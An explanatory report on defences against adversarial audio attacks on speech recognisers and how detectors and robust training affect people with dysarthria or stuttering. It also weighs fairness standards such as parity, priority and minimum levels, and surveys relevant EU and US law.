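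Noise training may be fairer partly because it has little effect. On Common Voice, the ordinary network had 87% clean accuracy and an area under the accuracy curve of 0.0003 out of a possible 0.3. The strongest noise training raised the area to 0.0016 and kept clean accuracy at 85%. Adversarial training with a limit of 0.01 raised the area to 0.028, but clean accuracy dropped to 72%. Someone with dysarthria who already repeats many commands might reasonably reject a 15-point loss in accuracy.

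A personal recogniser seems to fit the known-user case, since its only user supplies the training data. But if the user has ALS, the model's defences could soon be fitted to a voice the person no longer has. An hour or two of recordings is also little data for adversarial training, even if the recogniser starts from a good general model.

It seems more promising to do most of the adversarial training on a large group, such as the speakers in the Speech Accessibility Project, and then add attacked copies of the user's own recordings during personal adaptation. Nobody appears to have tried this. A test should compare the resulting model with one adapted on the same recordings without the attacks, using sentences recorded on later days, including days when the user is tired. If the extra resistance to attacks holds only for the sessions in the training data, the model has overfitted to those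 recordings.

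## Rejecting suspicious audio without rejecting disordered speech

If cleaning and robust training don't stop an attack, the system can still reject audio that looks attacked. A detector scores each recording for suspicion, and the system ignores any that score above a threshold. This suits a door lock, where a missed command usually does little harm. The risk is that the system will reject genuine commands from users with disordered speech. Developers tune detectors on genuine speech that is nearly always typical, and disordered speech may differ from it in some of the same ways that attacked speech does.

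Nobody appears to have published how often detectors of attacks on transcription systems reject genuine disordered speech. The closest evidence comes from work on accents, background noise, denoising and synthetic voice detection.

### Unusual internal features

Some detectors examine the vectors inside the recogniser. In neural rejection, one of the two methods that Richards and colleagues tested, a second classifier learns from the vectors the network produces just before its final decision. This classifier is less confident about vectors far from its training examples, and the system rejects the audio when confidence is too low. One-class models learn only from normal audio, so they need no examples of attacks. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) uses one to protect speaker verification, which checks who is talking.

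These detectors measure distance from the training data, which is a problem for disordered speech because an unusual vowel may move a vector as far as an attack does. Adapting the recogniser to the user won't solve this unless the builder also refits the detector on the user's recordings. Of the tests discussed here, only the one by Richards and colleagues compares speaker groups, and it covers accent, age and gender.

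### Uncertain output probabilities

An attack may leave the recogniser less sure of its answer. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), in *DistriBlock*, measured this from the probabilities that a recogniser gives to each possible letter or piece of a word at every time step. One of their measures is entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

which is zero when the recogniser is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. The detector averages such a measure over the recording, fits a bell curve to the scores of genuine speech, and flags improbable scores.

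Disordered speech could raise the entropy even without an attack. In the earlier example with two candidate words, confidence was 98% for the typical speaker and 69% for the dysarthric one. The corresponding entropies are 0.10 and 0.62, so the dysarthric speaker's word looks about six times as uncertain.

The method works well on typical speech against attackers who don't know about it. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer tested seven recognisers in four languages and measured the AUROC, the probability that a random attacked recording looks more suspicious than a random genuine one. A simple version of the method averaged 0.99 on targeted attacks and added about 20 milliseconds per recording.

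Their tests with background noise are a rough substitute for a test on disordered speech. Noise doubled the Italian recogniser's WER from 16% to 32%, and the AUROC of a neural-network version of the detector fell from 0.996 to 0.910. The simple version's AUROC fell less, from 0.998 to 0.969. Dysarthria often raises error rates more than this noise did. Adapting a recogniser to its user should lower its uncertainty on that user's speech and so reduce false rejection, but this also seems untested.

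### Transcripts that change

Other detectors change the recording or the recogniser slightly and compare the transcripts. This works only if small changes disrupt an attack but leave the transcript of genuine speech nearly the same.

The temporal dependency method transcribes part of a recording separately and compares the result with the same part of the full transcript. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method failed completely on recordings of one or two words, which rules it out for short commands such as "lights off". Longer disordered speech could also cause trouble, because a decoder may need later words to recognise an unclear earlier one.

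Noise flooding measures how much random noise it takes to change the transcript. Attacked audio usually needs less, but genuine speech should also need less when the recognizer scores the correct words only slightly above the alternatives. The method is also slow, at about 7.4 seconds per recording.

A quicker method is to filter the audio and compare the transcripts from before and after. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer used it after an adaptive attack cut their simple detector's accuracy to 45%, no better than guessing. To avoid detection, the attack had to be much louder, with average SNRs of 5 to 18 dB instead of 31 to 54 dB. Removing high frequencies and background noise therefore changed the attacked transcripts considerably, and the comparison raised accuracy to 92%.

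This check could be especially bad for people with dysarthria. When de Groot and colleagues applied Noisereduce, a similar denoiser, to TORGO sentences, CER barely changed for typical speakers (1.3% to 1.4%) but rose from 22.7% to 38.2% for dysarthric speakers. Two transcripts of a sentence can't differ by more than the sum of their errors or by less than the difference between them, so denoising changed on average at most 2.7 characters per hundred for typical speakers and at least 15.5 for dysarthric speakers. A detector tuned on typical speakers would probably reject many dysarthric sentences that nobody had attacked.

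Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues leave the audio alone and change the numerical precision of the recogniser's calculations. They run it with one 32-bit and two 16-bit number formats and average the WER between each pair of the $K=3$ transcripts:

$$D(x) = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{WER}\big(f_i(x), f_j(x)\big)$$

Genuine audiobook speech averaged well under 1%, and the check took 0.08 seconds. AUROC was 0.91 to 0.98 for two recogniser designs, but only 0.75 to 0.86 for Whisper and another transformer model.

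Comparing transcripts made at different numerical precisions may cause fewer false rejections of disordered speech than the other comparisons. On the harder of two sets of audiobook recordings, Whisper's WER stayed at about 4.7% in all three precision formats. But disordered speech is much harder still, and rounding could change which of two nearly tied words Whisper picks. One such change is enough to get a short command rejected. A normal distribution fitted to one Whisper model's scores on genuine audio (mean 0.11%, standard deviation 1.57%) puts the cut-off that rejects 1% of genuine audio at about 3.8%. If one of the three transcripts of "lights off" contains one different word, the score is 33%.

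An attacker who knows about the check can optimise the perturbation for all three formats at once. Every such attack succeeded, and the detector did no better than chance. Combining precision changes with entropy forced the attacker to add more noise, but AUROC was still only 0.47 to 0.64. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues argue that people would hear the noise, but that doesn't help when a dictation is uploaded and nobody plays it back.

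### Refusals by accent

Measuring false rejection requires no attack, only genuine recordings and a count of refusals. The result depends on the threshold, so Richards and colleagues combined many thresholds $\alpha$ into one figure for each group $g$:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{FPR},g} = \int_{\alpha_{\min}}^{\alpha_{\max}} \text{share of group } g \text{ refused at } \alpha \; d\alpha$$

The thresholds ran from 0.001 to 1, so the area nearly equals the average refusal rate across them. The gap is again the largest difference in area between any two groups.

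One study compared neural rejection with randomised smoothing on single spoken words. In this version of smoothing, the system also uses the vote among the noisy copies to decide whether to answer. It refuses if a binomial test shows that the top word's lead over the second could easily be chance. Suppose "stop" beats "top" by 7 votes to 3. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 34% of the time, so the system refuses at the usual 5% level. For a 70–30 split, that probability is less than 0.01%, so the system accepts "stop".

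The table gives the results for Common Voice, the dataset with unknown users.

| | Neural rejection | Smoothing, from 10 to 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Area for all speakers | 0.337 | 0.116 to 0.001 |
| Gap between accents | 0.273 | 0.178 to 0.003 |
| Gap between age groups | 0.101 | 0.119 to 0.004 |
| Gap between genders | 0.014 | 0.069 to 0.002 |

With 1,000 copies, smoothing already had smaller gaps than neural rejection for accent, age and gender, so Richards and colleagues recommend rejection methods based on sampling.

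But the gaps shrank largely because smoothing stopped rejecting people's speech. With 10,000 copies, even a word with 51% of the votes passes the test, so a word planted by an attacker can pass too. Richards and colleagues left attack detection to future work, so their results don't show whether the fairer setting still protects anyone. Any remaining protection would have to come from the noise, which may drown out the perturbation.

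The measure also doesn't count wrong answers. If the added noise makes the system transcribe "stop" as "top" in 60% of the copies of a dysarthric speaker's recording, using more copies makes it more likely to return "top". A builder who uses smoothing should therefore count wrong commands as well as refusals.

The amount of computation grows with the number of copies. If one pass through a small command network takes a millisecond, 1,000 copies take one second and 10,000 take ten seconds, unless the hardware can process many at once. Richards and colleagues did not measure the delay. Smoothing is a realistic way to reject audio when the system recognizes a short list of commands, but not for dictation, because noisy copies rarely agree on a whole sentence.

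The result on AudioMNIST, the dataset with known users, is more encouraging for personal devices. Neural rejection had an area of only 0.005 there, against 0.337 on Common Voice, although differences between accents remained. AudioMNIST is also an easier dataset, so familiarity with the speakers may explain only part of the improvement. The result still supports fitting a detector to the user's own recordings.

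### Synthetic-speech detectors

Synthetic-speech detectors look for signs that a machine generated the voice, while attack detectors look for a perturbation, often in a genuine human recording. Synthetic-speech detectors are still relevant here because researchers have tested them on disordered speech.

*FairSSD* (Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2024) tested six detectors on 21,855 genuine clips from podcasts with people who stutter. It set each detector's threshold using ASVspoof, a standard collection of genuine and synthetic speech. The first three columns of figures show how much genuine speech each detector rejected at that threshold. The last column shows the equal error rate on stuttered speech, which is the share of genuine speech rejected at a threshold where the detector misses the same share of synthetic speech.

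| Detector | ASVspoof speech rejected | Fluent Common Voice speech rejected | Stuttered speech rejected | Equal error rate, stuttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSSDNet | 1.6% | 92–99% | 88% | 34.1% |
| Wav2Vec2-AASIST | 0.2% | 17–29% | 70% | 18.2% |
| Spec-ResNet | 10.1% | almost 100% | 96% | 47.2% |
| PS3DT | 4.5% | 42–81% | 52% | 22.4% |
| LFCC-GMMs | 3.7% | 100% | 97% | 49.1% |
| MFCC-ResNet | 11.6% | 72–89% | 87% | 46.9% |

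The six detectors that Yadav and colleagues tested seem to fail on almost any recording unlike those in ASVspoof. Their average equal error rate rose from 5.3% on ASVspoof to 36.3% on stuttered speech, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that the detectors are unfair to people with speech impairments. That conclusion is doubtful, because five of the six detectors rejected fluent volunteers from six groups of US speakers in Common Voice about as often as people who stutter, or more often.

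Only Wav2Vec2-AASIST was clearly worse on stuttered speech than on fluent US speech. But it also rejected fluent South Asian women in their twenties 52 percentage points more often than Canadian women of the same age. The other results imply a rejection rate of roughly 74% for the South Asian women, slightly above the rate for stuttered speech. This pattern is consistent with *A General Model for Deepfake Speech Detection* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), which found that the source of the genuine recordings affects the threshold a detector needs. Comparing fluent and stuttered passages from the same podcasts would better isolate the effect of stuttering.

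In a newer test, Akhtar, Girish and Singh (2026), in *HCFD*, passed recordings from English (TORGO) and Chinese dysarthria collections through seven neural codecs and treated the output as fake. A detector trained on a standard benchmark correctly classified only 36.7% of the English recordings and 34.0% of the Chinese ones. Training the same detector on these collections raised the figures to 56.1% and 54.8%, and a new design reached 96.6% and 93.2%.

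Accuracy doesn't distinguish between rejecting genuine speech and accepting fakes. The new design's equal error rates, 6.2% for English and 6.8% for Chinese, are more informative. At the threshold where both kinds of error are equally frequent, even this purpose-built detector would reject about one genuine recording in 16. Akhtar and colleagues give no separate results for healthy speakers, so the size of any gap between them and speakers with disordered speech is unknown.

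Better comparisons will need better data. *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 datasets and found that most had no demographic labels and only a few recorded even gender or language.

### What one threshold costs

Suppose a detector's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 for typical speech, 1 for dysarthric speech and 3 for attacked speech. These numbers are invented, but they give an AUROC of 0.98 for typical speech, which is close to the published results.

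| Threshold | Typical speech refused | Dysarthric speech refused | Refusals for a dysarthric user at 50 commands a day | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1.0% | 9.2% | 4.6 | 75% |
| 3.33 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 0.5 | 37% |

At the lower threshold, a typical user loses one command every two days, and the dysarthric user loses between four and five every day. Repeating the command may not help, because the feature that triggered the refusal could be present every time. The problem is also easy to miss in an overall average, since the detector refuses only 1.4% of genuine speech if one user in 20 has dysarthria and everyone gives the same number of commands.

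Raising the threshold to 3.33 for the dysarthric user brings false rejection back to 1% but halves the share of attacks caught. Neither setting looks attractive when attacks are rare. With one attack a month, the detector at the lower threshold rejects about 138 genuine commands a month and has a 75% chance of catching the attack. A user might reasonably switch it off.

The loss of protection in the example depends on the assumption that attacked speech has an average score of 3 whoever is talking. If an attack instead adds 3 to the speaker's usual score, attacked dysarthric speech averages 4, and a threshold of 3.33 still catches 75% of it. A builder can test which case is closer to the truth by attacking the user's own recordings and comparing their scores before and after.

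### Personal thresholds and other ways to respond

A personal threshold is the easiest remedy. The builder scores the user's genuine recordings and sets the threshold so that the detector refuses few of them. This takes many recordings, because with only 100, the threshold for a 1% refusal rate depends on the single most suspicious one. If the detector then refuses none of 300 further recordings, the true refusal rate is probably below 1%, provided the recordings are independent and resemble daily use.

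The recordings used to set a user's threshold should include slow, tired and hurried speech. In *InterBias-SV* (2026), a test of speaker verification, the average equal error rate on Common Voice was 19.2% when both recordings were fast and 33.6% when one was fast and the other normal. An attack detector may react differently, but a threshold set only on a user's good days is risky. Someone with ALS would also need a new threshold as their speech changes.

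On a shared device, the system must identify the speaker before choosing a threshold. An attacker could pose as the person with the most permissive threshold by playing a sound like the one Sun and colleagues used to cause speaker identification errors. A private device with one user avoids this problem.

Instead of refusing a suspicious command, the system can show a confirmation prompt, such as "Unlock the door?" In the example, 4.6 lost commands a day become 4.6 extra confirmations. If only the door lock needs this protection and the user unlocks the door twice a day, the prompt will appear about once every five days. With so few unlockings, the builder could drop the detector and require confirmation every time, which also covers attacks that the detector would miss. The user should confirm with a button or switch if possible, because an attacker who can fake "unlock the door" may also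 be able to fake "yes". A prompt can't help when an attack deletes the command, because the system has nothing to confirm.

A second input method, such as a head switch, an eye tracker or a large button, still works when the detector rejects the user's speech or an attack blocks it. It may be slower or more tiring than speech, which is presumably why the person uses voice control, so it suits the few commands that must always work. The builder should test it when the user is tired and in the position where they would need it.

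For a voice-controlled wheelchair, "stop" should bypass the detector, because refusing a real stop command could cause an injury and an unnecessary stop is usually just a nuisance. The system can check commands that start the chair more strictly. In dictation and captions, it can mark a suspicious passage and keep the text, so that after a false alarm the speaker only has to review the passage and doesn't lose it.

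## Judging whether a difference in robustness is unfair

A test may show that an attack does more damage to dysarthric speech than to typical speech, or that a detector rejects dysarthric speech more often. Whether such a difference is unfair depends on what a service owes its users and on which difference is being judged, because a defence can narrow one gap while widening another.

### Four things that could be equal

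A recogniser could treat users equally in several ways. It could be equally accurate for everyone when nobody is attacking it, lose the same amount of accuracy for everyone under attack, or refuse the same share of everyone's genuine commands. It could also give everyone the same chance to recover from a failure in time, by repeating the command, confirming it or pressing a switch. Attack studies usually leave out recovery, although it often determines whether a failure does any harm.

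*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* gives equal loss a formal definition. If $\Delta(g)$ is the rise in group $g$'s error when the audio gets worse, then for any two groups

$$|\Delta(g) - \Delta(g')| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference one chooses to accept. The survey adapts this test from earlier work on worst-case attacks and applies it to realistic noise and channel changes.

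The invented numbers below describe a voice-controlled device with typical and dysarthric users. The last two columns are for commands that nobody has attacked.

| Set-up | Users | Correct, no attack | Correct, under attack | Genuine commands refused | Failures put right in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no defence | typical | 96% | 66% | 0% | 90% |
| | dysarthric | 80% | 40% | 0% | 50% |
| filter and detector | typical | 95% | 75% | 1% | 90% |
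| | dysarthric | 70% | 50% | 12% | 40% |
| same, but stricter for typical users | typical | 84% | 64% | 12% | 90% |
| | dysarthric | 70% | 50% | 12% | 40% |
| filter, detector and head switch | typical | 95% | 75% | 1% | 90% |
| | dysarthric | 70% | 50% | 12% | 90% |

The filter and detector reduce the accuracy lost under attack from 30 points to 20 for typical users and from 40 points to 20 for dysarthric users. If $\varepsilon$ is 5 points, the device now passes the survey's test. But when there is no attack, it gets only 70% of dysarthric users' commands right instead of 80%, and repeating a failed command works less often because the repeat tends to trigger the same refusal. In terms of correct commands alone, the defence helps dysarthric users only if attackers target more than half of their commands.

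The stricter version equalises refusals by making the detector reject 12% of typical users' commands too. Dysarthric users gain nothing directly from this. Philosophers call it levelling down, and engineers can do it by accident if they minimise the gap between groups instead of improving each group's results. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that refusal rates can be equal but high for everyone, and suggest that this may be acceptable if there is no alternative. The best argument for it is that a company whose typical customers lose 12% of their commands will probably fix the detector quickly.

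The head switch leaves recognition as unequal as before, but it helps dysarthric users most. When there is no attack, the device eventually carries out 97% of their commands, compared with 82% when the defence is used without the switch and 90% with no defence.

Overall refusal rates can also mislead. Suppose 20% of the audio reaching dysarthric users' devices is an attack, but only 2% for typical users. A detector that refuses 90% of attacks and 1% of genuine speech in both groups will refuse 19% of all audio for dysarthric users and 3% for typical users, even though it refuses genuine speech at the same rate for both. According to the survey, no useful detector can equalise both the overall refusal rate and the error rates when the groups face different amounts of attack. For people who depend on voice control, the refusal rate for genuine speech is the one to compare.

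### Which standard to apply

Parity, meaning equal results between groups, suits shared services. In a captioned meeting everyone depends on the same system, and captions that fail for one participant, as under selective muting, leave that person out of the conversation. Outsiders can check for parity without deciding how good captions need to be, but they must still choose among measures that may disagree. Apart from levelling down, the main difficulty is that full parity may be unattainable, because a recogniser would have to transcribe the most severely affected speakers far more accurately than speech-language pathologists do.

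Giving priority to the worst-off avoids levelling down, since making typical users worse off doesn't help the worst-off. An extra working command also matters more to someone who can't reach the light switch than to someone who uses speech for convenience. But it isn't obvious who is worst off. Someone with mildly affected speech who is paralysed and lives alone may depend on the recogniser more than someone with severely affected speech who can press buttons.

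Strict priority also ignores how much good the same effort could do elsewhere. If a month's work could raise either one user's success rate from 20% to 22% or fifty other users' rates from 60% to 90%, strict priority favours the one user. Most people would rather give the worst-off extra weight, which requires deciding how much.

Fairness can also be judged against a minimum level of performance, without comparing groups. For a wheelchair, the rule might be that "stop" works within two seconds, by voice or by switch, in at least 99 of 100 attempts, for every user and under every attack in the threat model. This suits safety functions well, because someone rolling towards a kerb needs the chair to stop whether or not it would have stopped for somebody else. However, any particular minimum is somewhat arbitrary, and large differences above it don't count. A company could also meet the minimum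 by declining to serve people for whom its system falls below it.

Reasonable accommodation means adjusting the system to one person, within limits of cost and practicality. Disordered voices differ so much that any rule for a whole group will fit some of its members badly. Accommodations include personal adaptation, a personal detector threshold and a second input method. However, the user usually has to ask for them, disclose a disability and do much of the work, such as recording hours of speech. Someone who doesn't know that a detector is rejecting their voice can't ask for a different threshold. What counts as reasonable may also depend on negotiation with the company that pays for the change.

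For commands that affect safety, a minimum level seems the best starting point, with accommodation as the way to reach it. In the invented example, requiring that at least 95% of unattacked commands eventually be carried out would rule out every set-up except the one with the head switch. Parity is more useful for detecting possible problems, because a large gap is a reason to look for a cause even if closing the gap turns out to be the wrong remedy. Priority can then help decide which problem to fix first.

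### Treating voices as noise

The survey criticises early fairness research for treating gaps in accuracy as robustness failures. Doing so assumes that variation between groups is noise to be reduced, when it may be a meaningful part of a speaker's identity. The criticism concerns ordinary accuracy, and the survey does not cover adversarial attacks. But the criticism seems to apply even better to denoisers, which can treat unusual speech as noise, and to detectors, which can flag it as an attack.

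Disability complicates the point about identity. Many people with dysarthria would presumably welcome clearer speech, while someone who stutters may not want software to make them sound fluent. According to the survey, scoring recognisers against transcripts without disfluencies can ignore how people who stutter want their speech represented. This hardly matters when the speech is a command to turn on a light, but a speaker may care whether the transcript of a published interview keeps their repetitions.

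Error rates can also miss failures that happen before recognition starts. Software that decides when someone has finished speaking relies on typical pause lengths, so it may cut off a person who pauses mid-sentence. A test on recordings already divided into sentences won't detect this problem, however many attacks it includes.

The reply to the survey's criticism is that measured error gaps still reveal practical harm. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) cites an audit in which five commercial recognisers had a WER of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Whatever the explanation, Black speakers faced nearly twice as many errors for the same amount of speech. The survey acknowledges that such measurements made bias visible.

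Shamsaie and Modarressi add that the voice alone may not explain such a gap. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, but it matters much less to a person whose wheelchair didn't stop on command.

The criticism is therefore more convincing as an objection to some remedies than as a reason to stop measuring. A high error rate doesn't mean that the voice needs correcting, because the builder can adapt the recogniser, allow longer pauses or add a switch instead.

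### Who defines the groups

Clinicians group speakers by diagnosis or severity, but a builder cannot tell from either label which commands fail or what else the person can operate. Broad groups can also hide problems. Richards and colleagues imagine an industrial robot that rejects spoken commands from men in their twenties with Indian accents. Separate averages for age, gender and accent might not reveal this failure.

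Dividing speakers into finer groups soon leaves too few people in each. The Common Voice test set that Richards and colleagues used had 49 combinations of gender, accent and age, 14 of which did not occur in the training data. Adding diagnosis and severity would leave many groups with a single member. Results for each person are also useful because a system that is fair across groups may still be unfair to individuals.

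Another option is to group people by function, for example those who can't use a touchscreen, or those for whom at least one command in five fails. This needs no diagnosis and closely reflects what matters in daily life. But it can't show whether people with a particular condition are at greater risk, so it doesn't fully replace health labels.

Collecting health labels requires careful consent, partly because a voice can identify the speaker even when the recording is unnamed. Someone who agrees to train a personal recogniser has not agreed to have a diagnosis stored with the recordings, or to let researchers use the recordings in adversarial attacks and publish the results. It would be fairer to ask about each use separately, and to let people use the product without sharing a diagnosis.

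The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends its AI Act, also lets developers process sensitive personal data without relying on consent, if the processing is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must protect the data, may not pass it to others, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. For systems that the Act does not class as high-risk, the regulation permits this processing but does not require developers to look for bias.

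These safeguards could make robustness tests harder to repeat, because the developer may need to test a new model or attack on the same speakers after deleting their data. The ban on sharing also limits how far outsiders can check the result, unless the speakers have separately agreed to take part in research.

The survey argues that people affected by a speech system should be able to question whether it is designed for the right goal, even when it is accurate. Consenting to data collection doesn't give disabled users that say. For a detector, they should be able to question the trade-off between rejecting genuine commands and missing attacks. Researchers seem not to have asked disabled users which error they would rather accept. A builder could describe each setting by its effect on daily use, such as "this one will reject about five of your commands a day", and let the user choose. The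 user's preference should count for less when other people bear the risk, as with a powered wheelchair on a crowded pavement.

Users also need someone to complain to. According to the survey, when several companies supply parts of a system, none may accept responsibility if the whole system fails. The suppliers of a wheelchair, its recogniser and its attack detector could each blame the other two. The wheelchair's maker could prevent this by agreeing in advance to handle every complaint.

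### What the law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also make systems as resilient as possible to errors and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns data unlike the training data, and a recogniser for disordered speech may need both.

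Article 15 does not require equal accuracy or robustness between groups, but Article 10, on data, requires providers to look for harmful or discriminatory bias. A provider could therefore publish one accuracy figure for all users and still have to investigate whether the training data disadvantages some of them.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed, and the rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

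Most voice products will probably never count as high-risk. Under the 2026 amendment, functions used only for assistance or convenience are not safety components unless their failure would endanger health or safety. A voice-controlled lamp is therefore unlikely to be a safety component, but a wheelchair's "stop" command might be. Even then, the system is high-risk only if product law requires an outside body to assess the chair.

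The European Union adopted the European Accessibility Act in 2019. Since 28 June 2025, it has applied to products such as computers, smartphones, payment terminals and ticket machines, and to consumer services such as banking, online shopping and electronic communications. A covered product that uses speech must offer alternatives to vocal input and to identifying users by biometrics such as their voice. It must also give users enough time, which could help people whose pauses make a device stop listening. The Act sets no maximum error rate for speech recognition.

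The Act's fallback criteria may leave a gap for people with both a speech disorder and limited hand movement. These criteria apply where the more specific requirements don't address a function. A product that needs vocal input must then have at least one mode that works without it, and a product that needs manual actions must have one that works without fine motor control or hand strength. A device with a touchscreen and voice control appears to meet both criteria, yet someone with severe dysarthria and little use of their hands may be unable to use either mode. The Act's broader requirements, including connections for assistive technology such as a head switch, may close this gap, but builders should test their products for this combination of impairments.

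Article 16(l) of the AI Act, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to comply with these accessibility rules. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in its analysis *EU AI Act*, interprets this as applying only to systems already covered by accessibility law. On that reading, a voice-controlled wheelchair may have to resist attacks under the AI Act without having to offer an alternative to speech under accessibility law.

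The table shows how the two Acts would probably apply to some typical products. The details of a product can change the answer.

| Product | AI Act, Article 15 | European Accessibility Act |
|---|---|---|
| voice assistant on a phone or computer | probably not | yes |
| voice-operated ticket machine | probably not | yes, though countries may allow older machines for up to 20 years |
| consumer video calls with captions | probably not | yes, for the calling service |
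| separate voice-controlled lamp or door lock | probably not | probably not |
| voice-controlled wheelchair | from August 2028, if product law requires outside assessment | probably not |
| dictation software for doctors | probably not, unless it is also a medical device | probably not |
| recogniser in a job-interview tool | from December 2027 | probably not |

US disability law relies more on accommodation. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers with at least 15 employees to make reasonable accommodations for a qualified worker's known limitations, unless this would cause undue hardship. A warehouse that controls its machines by voice, for example, might have to give a worker with dysarthria a keypad or an adapted recogniser. Businesses open to the public must make reasonable changes to their practices, unless these would fundamentally alter what they offer. The Act generally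 governs how employers, public bodies and businesses treat people, and does not regulate how manufacturers design the goods they sell.

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act covers technology that federal agencies buy or use. Under its standards, technology that takes spoken input must have at least one mode that doesn't require speech. Neither US law sets a maximum error rate for recognisers or a minimum resistance to adversarial attacks.
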